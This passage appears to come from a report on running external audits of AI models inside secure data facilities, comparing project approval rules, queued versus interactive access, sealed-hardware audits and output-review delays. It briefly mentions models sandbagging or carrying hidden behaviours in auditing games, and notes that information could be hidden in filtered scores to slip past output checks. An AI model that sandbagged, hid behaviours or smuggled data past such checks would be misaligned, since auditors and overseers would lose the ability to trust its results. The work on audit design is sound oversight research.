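Even a good estimate from economics would need adjusting before use in audits. A typical FSRDC project lasts 36 to 60 months, so a six-month approval adds between a tenth and a sixth to its length. An audit meant to finish before a model's release may have only a few weeks in total.

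### When a result points outside the approval

Suppose an auditor in the Russian case has approval to find out which words in a prompt make the model reply in Russian. Her results suggest that no single word does, and that the explanation may lie in the training data, which she does not have permission to examine.

NCHS treats adding a colleague, a missing variable or a modified output as a minor change, which needs an updated application and an expedited review. A new research question, a change of scope or data outside the scope needs a new application and a full review. UK LLC, a British service that holds data from long-running population studies, has a similar rule in *Requesting an amendment*. If new data don't fit the approved project, the team has to apply again.

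The approval process for the Secure Research Service at Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) looks more flexible. ONS wants the aims and methods in the application, as the American agencies do, but ADR UK's *Introducing the Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service at ONS* (2025) lists scope among the things researchers can ask to change in an existing project. Still, the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 28 June 2024* (2024) record "scope creep" as one of the concerns in a discussion of a lighter form for renewing projects after five years.

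An auditor working inside the facility might be able to run the forbidden analysis anyway. She would break the terms of her approval, and the result would be of little use because output review also checks purpose. The network's handbook on disclosure review, FSRDC (2024), prohibits releasing any result outside the approved scope. She can't discuss a result with anyone outside until it has been cleared.

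This is an inconvenience for an economist, but a safety auditor could see signs of dangerous behaviour in an experiment approved for another purpose and have no permission to report them. An audit agreement should name someone outside the developer whom the auditor is allowed to tell immediately about any serious finding, whatever question led to it. The details can go through the ordinary review later.

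### Why custodians want the questions fixed first

Custodians have good reason to want narrow purposes, because people and firms gave their information on certain terms. Under the US criteria, a project must be consistent with the privacy notices or consent statements they saw. A model's activations don't belong to survey respondents, but training data and users' conversations may come with similar promises.

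Reviewers also can't judge the risk of a result they know nothing about. The U.S. Census Bureau asks which groups a researcher will report on, because a table that splits businesses by both detailed industry and place soon has only a few businesses in each cell. It warns that riskier output means a longer review and a lower chance of release. A developer similarly has reason to treat a table of probe scores differently from an unspecified set of activations. A vague purpose would also make it easier for an auditor to hide an attempt to obtain trade secrets.

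The other argument is that a researcher who tests enough hypotheses will find something by luck. If she runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she then reports only the test that gave a positive result, as though she had planned it from the start, her readers can't tell that she ran the others. Audits are prone to this problem because auditors are looking for faults, and they can wrongly flag harmless models, as in the sandbagging game.

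Project approval protects data much better than it prevents chance findings, but it does provide a modest safeguard against them. The US government publishes the abstract and approval date of every approved project, and since the abstract is supposed to contain the hypotheses, anyone can later compare the paper with the plan. Researchers can still choose among versions of an analysis after seeing the results, because the Census Bureau doesn't make them list every version. NCHS states that its approval does not endorse a project's merit or methods.

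Defenders of exploration answer that researchers first need a way to find hypotheses. When the researchers investigating the Russian replies began, they could not have named the untranslated training examples in a project application, because they did not yet know about them.

Economists can do much of their exploring with published tables and survey extracts, and with other people's papers, before they apply for confidential records. Auditors can likewise explore a released model before they apply by sending it prompts, which often exposed the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. Outsiders can't prompt an unreleased model until someone grants them access, so auditors know least when they apply to audit a model before its release, and these audits also have the tightest deadlines.

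A hypothesis may pass by luck when researchers test it on the same evidence that suggested it. To avoid this, an auditor can explore freely on some transcripts, write down her hypothesis, and test it on others that she set aside at the start. Since she works on the custodian's system, the custodian can also log every experiment. If one edit to a prompt had an effect and 40 others didn't, the log lets readers see that and treat the result with caution.

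This deals with false findings but not with a developer's worry about trade secrets. That worry depends much more on what the auditor can do to the model and what she can take away than on her hypothesis, so rules about methods and outputs address it more directly than a list of questions does.

### Leaving room for exploration

The simplest remedy is a broad programme approval, which lets the auditor pursue a named behaviour or family of questions for a fixed period. The nearest precedent among the US rules is the Census Bureau's five-year sample project, though even there the applicants named all four papers. With a broad approval, the auditor doesn't have to interrupt a chain of experiments to seek another approval. But reviewers have less to go on at the start, so they may take longer or refuse.

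A custodian could instead approve a list of methods and materials and let the auditor choose among them. The list might include editing prompts, reading activations, steering, and copying activations from one run to another. This suits interpretability because one activation reading usually carries about the same risk as another. The list would also need exclusions, since a method's risk can depend on its target. For example, it could allow steering a model towards Russian but exclude steering it towards giving instructions for a weapon.

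Lists of methods go out of date because methods can become available or unavailable during a project. The organisers of the sandbagging game allowed training only after the first phase. The DataHub project proposed a demanding method for linking records, using a computing platform that had handled it before. The owners retired that platform after the project began, and the secure environment had nothing comparable.

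A fast amendment route keeps the original approval narrow and makes changes easy, but it works only if amendments are reviewed quickly. Within the two-week limit that Nanda's team sets, a review of two working days would use up a fifth of the time, while one of 53 days, the average for a single-agency review, would outlast the project. NCHS gives no figure for its expedited reviews. For an audit, the route would probably need one person on call with the authority to approve changes, since committees are hard to convene in a day.

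Amendments also reveal what the auditor suspects. If the developer approves each one, it can learn her hypothesis before she has tested it, for example from a request to search the training data for untranslated replies. The developer could then quietly fix the problem or prepare its defence. This is a reason to have a third party decide on amendments, or to arrange the project so that few are needed.

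These remedies work best together. A broad question keeps most new ideas within scope, a list of methods and outputs gives the developer something definite to assess, and amendments cover whatever the list left out. Some audits can do without this flexibility because the investigators and the company agree on the questions beforehand, as they did with the seven questions for the outside investigation of OpenAI in 2026.

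### Two scopes for the same audit

The table illustrates how an auditor might have written the Russian case as a narrow project and as a broad one.

| | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which words in this prompt, if any, cause the model to reply in Russian? | What causes the model to reply in a language the user did not write in? |
| Material | One transcript, with edited versions of its prompt | All test transcripts with such a reply, and searches of the training data |
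| Methods | Editing the prompt and reading activations | The same, plus probes, steering and copying activations between runs, in any order |
| Exclusions | Everything not listed | Training the model, exporting raw activations, studying other behaviours |
| What may leave | A table of edits and the language of each reply | A written finding, a table of results and up to ten short examples |
| Guard against lucky findings | A list of edits, fixed in advance | A written hypothesis, tested on transcripts set aside at the start |
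| Changes | New application | Two working days for a new method, full review for a new behaviour |

The narrow draft covers the first activation reading and the "champagne" test. Comparing transcripts in five languages would change the question from Russian to languages in general, so under a rule like NCHS's the auditor would probably have to apply again. She would have reason to suspect the training data only after that comparison, and investigating it would require another application. At 8 to 12 weeks each, the two reviews would add 16 to 24 weeks to an investigation of eight experiments.

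The broad draft covers all eight. She would still have to go back for approval before following up a different discovery, such as the model giving less accurate answers in some languages.

A developer might accept most of the broad draft but balk at giving access to the training data, which few outsiders see. Under the demonstrated-need criterion, it could fairly object that nobody has yet shown a reason to look there. The two sides could agree on the search in advance but not allow it until the auditor gives a third party a short, dated note with her hypothesis and the results that led to it. The third party would check only that the request fits the agreed question. The auditor could then run the search the same day, and the note would record what she expected to find before she looked.

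## Interactive sessions and queued jobs: what waiting does to exploration

Once an auditor's project is approved, how quickly she can move from one experiment to the next depends on how the facility runs her code and who has to review the results before she sees them. In the 1960s, computer scientists began studying how such waits affect people, at a time when many programmers shared one large machine and some waited hours to learn whether a program had worked. Later researchers tested how delays of seconds or less affect people exploring data. There appears to be no comparable experiment on interpretability, so these studies are the nearest evidence available.

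### Four ways to run an experiment

An auditor in an interactive session waits only for the computation, but such sessions are expensive for the facility. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024). In a private session, those chips stay reserved while the auditor thinks.

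A queue uses the hardware more fully, because other people's jobs can run while the auditor thinks. A less restrictive queue also lets her see her output inside the secure environment before anyone reviews it. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English health records, works roughly this way. Researchers never browse the records themselves. They write code against dummy data, submit it to run on the real records, and look at grouped results inside the environment before asking for them to be released.

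In the stricter version, the auditor sees only what the facility has released. LISSY, run by the LIS data centre in Luxembourg, works this way for household income surveys from many countries. Researchers send in a statistical program and get back its output, but never see a household's record.

Strict rules don't have to slow researchers down if software does the checking. Norway's microdata.no lets researchers type commands into a web browser and returns tables immediately, because the service applies its protections automatically, such as small random changes to the counts. Researchers see only protected results, but the work feels much like an interactive session. These protections suit counts and averages, but a developer couldn't use them to determine whether a description of its model's activations reveals a trade secret.

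In the fourth arrangement, the auditor and the other parties agree on a complete audit program. Sealed hardware then runs it without her involvement and releases only the agreed result.

To calculate the waiting time for each arrangement, suppose an investigation has *k* steps, each dependent on the one before. Each step spends time *q* in the queue and *r* running, a review takes *v*, and agreeing on a sealed program takes *a*. The table leaves out the auditor's thinking time and assumes that when she can see results inside, only the conclusion has to leave.

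| Arrangement | When the auditor sees a result | Total wait for *k* dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive session | As soon as it has run | *k* × *r* + *v* |
| Queue, results visible inside | After the queue and the run | *k* × (*q* + *r*) + *v* |
| Queue, released results only | After the queue, the run and a review | *k* × (*q* + *r* + *v*) |
| Fixed program in sealed hardware | When the whole program has finished | *k* × (*a* + *r*), if each step needs a new program |

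If each job in the Russian case's chain of four steps runs for 10 minutes, the interactive auditor waits 40 minutes in total. An auditor whose jobs each queue for 50 minutes first waits four hours. Both then go through one review. An auditor who sees only released results waits the same four hours plus four reviews. Unless review is very fast, it adds far more delay than the queue.

### Interpretability experiments on a shared model

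Some interpretability researchers already send their experiments to a machine they don't control. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US research service that keeps large open models loaded and lets many people experiment on them at once. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a Python package. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built both because few researchers can run the largest models. Of the interpretability papers they surveyed from February 2023 onwards, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard exam of general knowledge, although far more capable open models existed.

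In one example, a researcher gives a model the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its internal values to a high number, which makes it continue with "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight records all her instructions as a graph, a structured list of operations showing where each one connects to the model's own arithmetic, instead of running them line by line. It sends the graph to NDIF, whose servers carry out the operations while the model runs and return only the values she marked for saving.

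Each experiment is technically a submitted job, even if the answer arrives quickly. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took about six seconds to load an 8-billion-parameter model on their own cluster, and a third of a second to copy activations between runs for 32 examples. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, up to the largest model they tried, with 66 billion parameters. NDIF skips the loading but adds a roughly constant communication delay, and it was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. These figures cover only computation and communication, so waiting behind other users would add to them.

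Researchers can now use the service routinely. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models of up to 405 billion parameters, with others loaded on demand, and NDIF's *Get Started* describes access as free for researchers.

NDIF has some of the features a secure facility would need. Users can't reach the model's parameters directly, and one user's changes don't affect another's experiment. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, by contrast, let researchers run arbitrary code on a model, so each researcher needed a separate copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could feasibly offer this kind of access to proprietary models while keeping the parameters secret, though NDIF doesn't host such models.

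A company would have to add a check on what the system returns to researchers. NDIF returns whatever the researcher marks for saving, which is harmless with an open model but could leak raw activations from a proprietary one. Because each experiment arrives as a list of operations, software could inspect it before it runs and refuse any that would save more than, say, a single score. Nobody appears to have tested such a check on a proprietary model, and a determined user might hide information in the scores.

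Many experiments would still pass such a filter. In one comparison, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues copied activations between runs, calculated on the server how this changed the model's answer, and returned only the resulting number. They did this for speed, and it was faster than a rival system that sent the activations back and forth. The same design would also give a reviewer much less to read.

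An auditor can also use these tools to test her code before submitting it. Changing one setting switches NNsight code from a local model to a remote one, and the package can check tensor shapes and data types before sending anything. She could get her code working on a local open model, where a mistake wastes only seconds, and then submit it to the secure queue.

### A fixed audit in sealed hardware

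If a program will run only once, researchers need to get the code working beforehand. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run such a program when the auditor and the developer don't trust each other. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code and test data. The hardware then starts up from published software and produces a signed statement of what it is running. Once the auditor and the developer have checked that statement, the auditor sends in the code and data, and the developer sends in the model, all encrypted. The program runs and produces a single aggregated result. The hardware signs a record that ties this result to digital fingerprints of the model, code and data, and the record goes into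 a public log.

The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model to answer them, and the auditor never gets the weights. Outsiders don't have to trust the developer or the auditor to report the score accurately, but they do have to trust the hardware maker. The parties agree in advance on what information will be released, so nobody has to review it afterwards.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The sealed hardware had no graphics chips and limited memory, so they compressed the model. It answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. The same number would take about 8 minutes and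 cost $0.12 on the graphics chip, which processed 202 tokens a second.

Much of this gap comes from the lack of graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in encryption could cut the overhead to about fivefold. When they wrote, such chips could not be combined to run one sealed model, so the largest models would not have fitted.

In a sealed audit, getting only a single result hinders exploration more than speed does, so sealed hardware is best suited to claims that everyone already knows how to test. If an audit returned a surprisingly low score, like the one Goyal and colleagues' probes got on new kinds of lie, an auditor who wanted to know why would have to write a new program, get it agreed and run the audit again.

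An investigator agent could in principle be the sealed program and run a whole chain of experiments before releasing any output. But it would report its finding in words, and somebody would have to check those words for secrets, so output review would be needed again.

### Programmers and the two-hour wait

Early computing centres faced a similar choice between batch processing and time-sharing. In batch processing, a programmer handed in a job and collected the output later. Time-sharing let several people type commands into one machine and get answers while they sat there. Time-sharing needed more expensive equipment, and its critics thought it would make programmers careless, so managers wanted to know whether it was worth the money.

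Grant and Sackman ran one of the first controlled comparisons of online and offline debugging, reported with a companion experiment on trainees in Sackman, Erikson and Grant's *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (1966). Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze. Each programmer debugged one program at a terminal and the other by handing written instructions to the experimenters and waiting two hours for every result. Most of them complained about the wait, although it was considerably shorter than the wait at most computing centres of the time.

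Debugging the algebra program took an average of 34.5 hours at the terminal and 50.2 hours with the delay. The maze program took an average of 4.0 and 12.3 hours. Individual times varied widely, and the slowest programmer spent 170 hours debugging the algebra program while the fastest spent 6. With only 12 people, the raw difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. It became significant once the researchers adjusted for skew in the scores and for how long each person had taken to write the code.

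The hours include waiting time, so the result doesn't show that the delay made anyone think less well. The extra 8.3 hours on the maze program equal about four two-hour waits, and the extra 15.7 hours on the algebra program equal about eight. A programmer who worked just as well in both conditions and needed a few runs to find the errors could have produced the same figures.

The trainee experiment gives some reason to think that interruptions delay programmers by more than the wait itself. Nine trainees worked on two simpler problems, and in the slower condition they had to leave the system after every run and queue for a free terminal, usually for minutes. They averaged 4.7 hours on a sorting program in that condition, compared with 0.7 in the faster one, and 13.6 hours on a puzzle, compared with 9.2. Sackman and colleagues say that this gap was considerably larger than the waiting time.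 They suggest that a programmer with constant access doesn't have to "warm up" and recall the details of the problem each time. But the evidence is weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time even if the interruptions had no effect.

The computer scientist Butler Lampson thought the main experiment revealed little about good interactive systems. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, he points out that the terminal condition was slow. Any change to the source code meant retranslating the whole program, which took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal for something like the algebra program. On the better systems then coming into use, changing a line took about 10 seconds. The experiment therefore often compared a two-hour wait with a ten-minute one, and may have understated what a fast system could do.

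Grant and Sackman had also drawn a straight line to predict how debugging time would change with the length of the wait. Lampson saw no reason to take the line seriously, because they had tested only one wait length. The same objection applies to extrapolating their result from two hours to two days.

Other comparisons soon followed, and Sackman put ten of them into a table, which *Interactive Programming* (Reaser and Carrow, 1975) reprints. Of the nine that reported working hours, five found that people needed fewer hours with interactive access, three found that they needed fewer with batch processing, and one found no real difference. The median advantage for interactive access was 1.2 to 1, much smaller than its supporters had claimed. Batch processing used less computer time, by a median of 1.8 to 1.

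One of the five systems counted as interactive was really a very fast batch system, which its designer called "instant" batch and Sackman treated as a simulation of time-sharing. Its advantage over ordinary batch was 1.2 to 1, the same as the median for the whole table. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from a short wait, however the machine provides it.

Working hours can be a poor measure of the main benefit, though, as Gold's experiment at MIT suggests. Its participants, who were not programmers, used a computer to help with an open-ended management problem, where solutions could be better or worse and there was no obvious point to stop. In Sackman's table, the interactive users have only a slight advantage in hours, 1.2 to 1, and used 5.7 times as much computer time. But according to the summary of *Time-sharing and batch-processing*, the two systems cost the same overall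 and the interactive users performed much better. Interactive use would probably have cost significantly less if those users had stopped once they matched the batch users' performance.

An audit is more like Gold's problem than like debugging a maze program. The auditor usually has a fixed amount of time, and what matters is how much she understands by the end. Comparing only how quickly people finish a set task would leave out most of what she gains or loses.

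Reaser and Carrow wanted evidence from ordinary work because earlier studies had used small exercises. They compared 51 programming tasks at the US Army's Computer Systems Command, 24 done in batch and 27 with a new interactive system. Programmers spent 0.94 hours per line of code in batch and 0.46 hours with the interactive system. The cost per line was $11.95 in batch and $7.52 with the interactive system, even with the extra equipment.

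The interactive system had one terminal for every seven programmers, and at busy times a single command could take several minutes. Many programmers therefore edited their code at the terminal, sent it to a background queue to run, and let someone else sit down. The system mostly saved them legwork. In batch mode, almost 16% of the time on a job was unproductive, spent walking to the computer centre or looking for a free machine to punch cards. With the terminals, they could submit a job from their desks, see where it stood in the queue and get on with something else.

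Reaser and Carrow don't describe how supervisors assigned tasks to the two systems, so the interactive system may have received easier ones. Programmers at terminals also tended to add comments to their code, which would make the interactive system's figures look better if the researchers counted comments as lines. Still, a queue seems to have served people quite well when they could easily submit work and collect results. An auditor who can see results inside the boundary might likewise do nearly as well with a quick queue as with a reserved session.

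### Delays of seconds

The experiments on exploring data are closer to interpretability research in one respect, because participants had no set task to finish. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer asked 16 people with data analysis experience to explore two large datasets, one of US flights and one of places where phone app users had checked in. They spent up to half an hour on each and said aloud whatever they noticed.

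For one of the two collections, the system took an extra half second to respond to each main operation. Liu and Heer had first tried a full second, but people in a pilot study found the system unusable. With the half-second delay, participants looked at less of the data and made observations, general statements and hypotheses at a lower rate. They also moved less often between observing something and asking what might explain it. The drop in observations was mainly in those that linked several charts, which people normally made by sweeping the mouse across one chart and watching the others change. The delay made this harder to do. The rate of observations from a single chart didn't fall significantly.

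Of the 16, six hadn't noticed any difference in speed, and 15 didn't think it had affected what they did. If auditors are similar, asking them whether a delay bothers them is a poor way to find out how it affects their work.

People who started with the slower system also made fewer observations and general statements in their second session, even though the delay was gone. Liu and Heer don't establish why, but the participants may have formed cautious habits and kept them. This is a small reason to give an auditor her fastest access at the start of a project, when, in Nanda's description of research, she would be exploring.

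*How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment with longer waits. The researchers gave 24 students three datasets and counted the facts each student reported. Students averaged 1.48 facts a minute with nearly instant results, and 1.07 when they had to wait 6 or 12 seconds for every chart. A third system showed a rough chart at once and refined it over the same 6 or 12 seconds. Students using it averaged 1.36 facts a minute, which was not statistically significantly different from the average with instant results.

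Battle, Crouser and colleagues note in *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior* that this experiment found no consistent difference between waits of 6 and 12 seconds. Each student experienced only one of the two waits, which left 12 people in each group, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that the harm grows in proportion to the delay. Most of the harm may come from interrupting someone's train of thought, which a 6-second wait would do about as much as a 12-second one.

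The effect of delay also depends on the task. Battle and colleagues had people search a large grid of bird pictures for a dinosaur, with and without delays, and gave hints that made the search easier or harder. In their first set of experiments, delay had a significant effect only on the easier searches. Battle and colleagues conclude that the type and difficulty of a task can change the effect of delay and sometimes eliminate it. Someone who spends ten minutes making sense of each result may hardly notice another ten seconds of waiting.

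A model audit could copy the rough early charts. If a job will run 3,000 transcripts through a model, the facility could show the auditor the results for the first 100 as soon as they are ready. She might see that the probe is broken and cancel the rest, or start thinking about the pattern while the job continues. This works when she can see results inside the boundary. If a reviewer had to clear every partial result, showing results early would only create more reviews.

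### When a wait makes people plan

Delay can lead people to plan more, and it doesn't always make them worse at solving problems. Liu and Heer report a study by Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne in which people slid numbered tiles into order on a small board. Players planned more in their heads and solved the puzzle in fewer moves when each move required typing a command instead of pressing a key. In a related study, *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) tested whether people plan more and act less when each step takes more time or effort. They did when the board was locked for four seconds after every move.

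Similar behaviour appears in *The influence of goal state access cost on planning*, an experiment in which 36 people rearranged blocks to match a target pattern. Some could see the target only after moving the mouse and waiting 2.5 seconds. This group planned more before moving blocks and less while moving them.

Critics of interactive computing had predicted something like this when they said instant answers would make programmers lazy. A person who can try anything without waiting may try things at random. Some students in the experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues said they used the wait to think, and one felt more confident about results that had taken longer. Another, who also found the time useful, worried about going in with an idea and missing things: "Without the loading time you could just randomly mess around with the data."

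That student's worry points to a difference between a puzzle and an investigation. Someone solving a sliding-tile puzzle knows what each move will do, so she can work through ten moves in her head and get the same answer as she would on the board. An auditor can't work out in her head how a language model will respond to an experiment. For example, anyone who had planned five experiments on the assumption that steering towards "peaceful" would make Anthropic's model less destructive would have had to throw most of them away.

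Planning helps most in the parts of an audit where the auditor can predict what will happen. She can decide in advance how many repeats she needs, which comparisons would rule out an obvious explanation, and what to test next for each possible result. A slow queue gives her a reason to do this planning, which is easy to neglect when access is fast. Where she has no idea what the model is doing, thinking longer before each experiment can't replace seeing the result.

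### From hours to days

The delays in these experiments range from half a second to two hours. An auditor who sees only released results may wait days, and the findings can't be reliably extrapolated to delays that long. During a wait of a few seconds, a person sits and watches the screen. During a two-hour wait she may start something else, and during a two-day wait she certainly will, so she loses less working time but more calendar time, which is what counts toward an audit's deadline.

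Each dependent step adds another wait, whatever the task and regardless of how waiting affects a researcher's thinking. Suppose an auditor needs half an hour to study a result and write the next job. In an eight-hour day, she can complete 12 rounds if results take ten minutes, three if they take two hours, and one if they arrive overnight. Cutting the wait from two hours to ten minutes gives her nine more rounds a day, while cutting it from ten minutes to one adds only three or four. A facility with limited money should therefore probably spend it on returning every queued result within minutes rather than on making some results instant.

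The debugging experiments may exaggerate how much waiting hurts an auditor who prepares, because they measured the kind of waiting that is now easiest to avoid. Grant and Sackman's programmers were waiting to find out whether their code worked, and an auditor can test hers on an open model before she enters the queue. She can't make her discoveries there in advance, because an open model won't have the same fault for the same reason.

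The studies of data exploration are more relevant to the remaining waits. In them, people tried less and noticed less when each look took slightly longer, even when they were unaware of the delay. The same tendency probably persists when a look takes two days. The auditor would probably first drop small tests of doubtful ideas, such as the "champagne" test in the Russian case, unless they thought to add them to a larger batch.

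Long gaps also make it harder to remember what one was doing, which the short experiments barely address. If the trainees did lose time recalling the problem after a few minutes away, an auditor returning after three days will lose more. She can reduce the loss by writing down, when she submits a job, what she expects to see and what she'll do for each possible result. Those notes would also serve as the dated record of hypotheses that guards against lucky findings.

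Researchers could test the effect of waiting directly by giving several teams the same auditing game, model and number of experiments, and making some teams wait a day for each set of results. They would have to assign the teams at random and use enough of them that differences in skill, which were huge among Grant and Sackman's programmers, didn't hide the effect. People are expensive, so the first version might use investigator agents. An agent doesn't get bored or forget the problem overnight, so researchers could imitate a long wait by limiting how many times it can look at results and then choose more experiments. If agents allowed four looks found as many hidden behaviours as agents allowed forty, with the same total number of experiments, slow access would matter less than these older studies suggest.

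## Output review: how long it takes and why

An auditor who sees only released results must wait for output review before each step that depends on an earlier result, so her pace depends largely on how long a review takes. The most detailed public figures on review times come from OpenSAFELY, the English health-records platform.

### One request, from submission to release

Suppose an OpenSAFELY researcher wants to show five tables on a drug's side effects to a colleague who has no access. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) sets out the steps. She opens the tables in Airlock, the platform's software for viewing and releasing files, and checks them for anything that could identify a patient. She then fills in a form explaining what each file shows and how she has protected the people in it. Two trained checkers review the same files, without seeing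 the raw records behind them, and each gives a verdict on every file.

OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* lists three verdicts. "Approve" means the file can be released. "Approve subject to change" means the kind of output is acceptable but the file has a fault to fix. "Reject" is for kinds of output that may not be released, such as figures for individual medical practices. If both checkers approve everything, they release the files to a website where her project colleagues can see them. Publishing them requires further approval from NHS England.

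Suppose a researcher's table gives rounded counts next to percentages calculated from the exact counts. If 52 of 1,000 patients had a side effect, rounding 52 to 50 hides the exact number, but a percentage of 5.2% reveals it. Unrounded counts, including those that can be recovered from percentages like this, cause about 30% of OpenSAFELY's rejections. According to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025), a researcher whose request is returned has to explain the file, withdraw it, or run a new job with different protections. If she changes the file, she has to resubmit it for another check.

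OpenSAFELY aims to reply within five working days. If a researcher has to correct a table and resubmit it, the correction takes her one day, and both replies take the full five days, OpenSAFELY releases the table on the eleventh working day. This still meets the target, which covers each reply rather than the total time to release.

OpenSAFELY publishes the causes of rejection but not how often it sends requests back, so outsiders can't calculate the average time to release. If reviewers send back a share *p* of submissions in each round, a result needs 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) rounds on average, or 1.5 rounds if they send back a third.

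In one newsletter, the Secure Research Service at ONS, Britain's statistics office, told researchers to expect an answer in five working days. If staff raised a query, the five days would start again once the researcher replied, so a small question on day four could nearly double the wait.

### Minutes of work, days of waiting

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* reports that researchers made 447 requests from July 2021 to October 2022. The monthly number rose from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 by late 2022. The median request contained 5 files, and three quarters contained fewer than 13. The checkers answered 49% of requests within 2 days and 91% within 7, which was the target at the time.

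From August to October 2022, checkers also logged how long they spent on 75 of the requests. About 55% took less than 10 minutes of work and about 95% took less than 30.

Most of the turnaround must therefore have been waiting, at least for requests that took more than a day or so. If two checkers each spent 30 minutes on a request and the researcher got her answer after two days, the checking took one hour out of 48.

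The inference has limits. The institute published the two sets of figures separately, so they don't show how long the checkers worked on the requests that took longest to answer. Some of the 9% that missed the seven-day target may have needed hours of thought, and the log of only 75 requests may include few or none of these. The checkers also timed themselves, and it isn't clear whether a logged time covers one checker or both, so the calculation above allows 30 minutes for each.

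A few long reviews also used a lot of the checkers' time. Requests that took 30 to 40 minutes can have made up only about 5% of the log, but they accounted for just over 30% of the time spent. (Both figures are approximate, and they fit together only if most of the other reviews were very short.)

The researchers probably waited because the checkers had other jobs, and a request couldn't be reviewed until two of them had time for it. The service probably had enough working hours overall. Forty requests a month, each taking two checkers half an hour, come to 40 hours, or about one person's working week. The institute had trained more than 40 people to do this work, although not all of them may have been active.

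If so, an audit could avoid much of the delay without hiring many people. If two checkers agreed to clear requests at four o'clock every afternoon, the work would take up little of their week, and a routine table submitted in the morning would be released the same day. No service in these sources has tested this arrangement.

Newer figures are less detailed but consistent with the older ones. In 2025, the Bennett Institute said that checkers had answered most requests in under seven days and that most checks took under 30 minutes. Counting weekends, OpenSAFELY's current target of five working days is about the same as its old target of seven days.

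### Longer waits elsewhere

ONS also had a five-day target. In its May 2023 *Service updates* newsletter, it blamed high demand and "limited internal resource" for delays and advised researchers to allow at least 10 working days. By November, ONS reported that recent clearance times had averaged closer to 15. Unlike at OpenSAFELY, this looks like a true backlog, with more work arriving than the team could do.

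In September of that year, ONS was prioritising code and publication-ready outputs over "pre-publication" requests. That made sense for a service that exists to get research published. Exploratory work needs the opposite order, because researchers choose the next experiment using results that are never ready for publication, and those results would have gone to the back of the queue.

ONS has since moved to a single level of clearance. It previously had three, with stricter checks for outputs that researchers could use more widely. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) describes the change but gives no timings from before or after it. The quarterly figures that ONS updated in October 2026 cover project approval and the supply of data, but not output clearance. The 15-day average from 2023 therefore appears to be the latest one ONS has made public, and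 it may be well out of date.

The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee runs a secure environment for Scottish health data. In *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*, HIC tells researchers to expect 1 to 3 days for simple files such as summary reports and tables. Staff assess requests only on weekdays. AI models "may take significantly longer", and HIC gives no upper limit. If HIC rejects a file, the researcher can argue that it is safe, but HIC makes the final decision.

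| Service | Published time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY, 2021 to 2022 | 49% in 2 days, 91% in 7 | First reply |
| OpenSAFELY, current target | 5 working days | First reply |
| ONS, target in 2023 | 5 working days | Restarts after a query |
| ONS, average in late 2023 | Close to 15 working days | Clearance |
| HIC, simple files | 1 to 3 days | Approval |
| HIC, AI models | "Significantly longer" | Approval |

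These services aren't strictly comparable, since they hold different data and measure review time between different points. But the pattern of short checks and long waits seems general. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), which several British data organisations signed, says that checking one output should take minutes but that clearance can take ten days in some facilities because of the volume of requests.

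### Why projects make so few requests

The 84 OpenSAFELY projects had made a median of two requests each, and about 60% had made five or fewer. Many of the projects were still running, so their final totals will have been higher.

OpenSAFELY researchers can see their grouped results inside the environment, so they can try one analysis after another and ask for a release only when they have something to publish or discuss. Many projects may therefore need only two reviews, and review may hardly affect them.

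But the researchers may also have saved up their results. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* tells them to prepare all their outputs together, and says that releases should usually be for final results, apart from a small number for discussion with outside collaborators. Other environments can give researchers stronger reasons to wait. Kavianpour and colleagues found that some of the secure environments in their interview study limited the number of exports or charged more for frequent ones, and one allowed only two releases for a student project. Across the 22 environments, some projects exported results daily and others only at the end.

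Researchers who work with patient data have another reason to wait. OpenSAFELY warns that rerunning a study after a short time can give slightly different counts, because patients move and doctors add records late. In an example from Kavianpour and colleagues, one release describes 26 patients and the next describes 27, so anyone who compares them learns something about the extra patient. The checkers may therefore refuse the second release even though it would have been acceptable by itself.

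The number of files doesn't show which explanation is right. A large request might come from researchers who saved everything for the end, or from a project with many supplementary tables. To find out, OpenSAFELY would have to count how many jobs each project ran between releases and ask researchers whether they had put off sharing anything useful.

Saving up results for review does little harm unless someone who needs to see them, such as the person with the best idea for the next experiment, lacks access. OpenSAFELY forbids researchers from sharing unreleased results, even by describing them aloud, letting someone look over their shoulder or sharing a screen. Under such a rule, a specialist in another organisation would need her own access to help with an odd pattern of activations, which is a reason to include more people on the original application than seem necessary.

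### Changes that don't need new software

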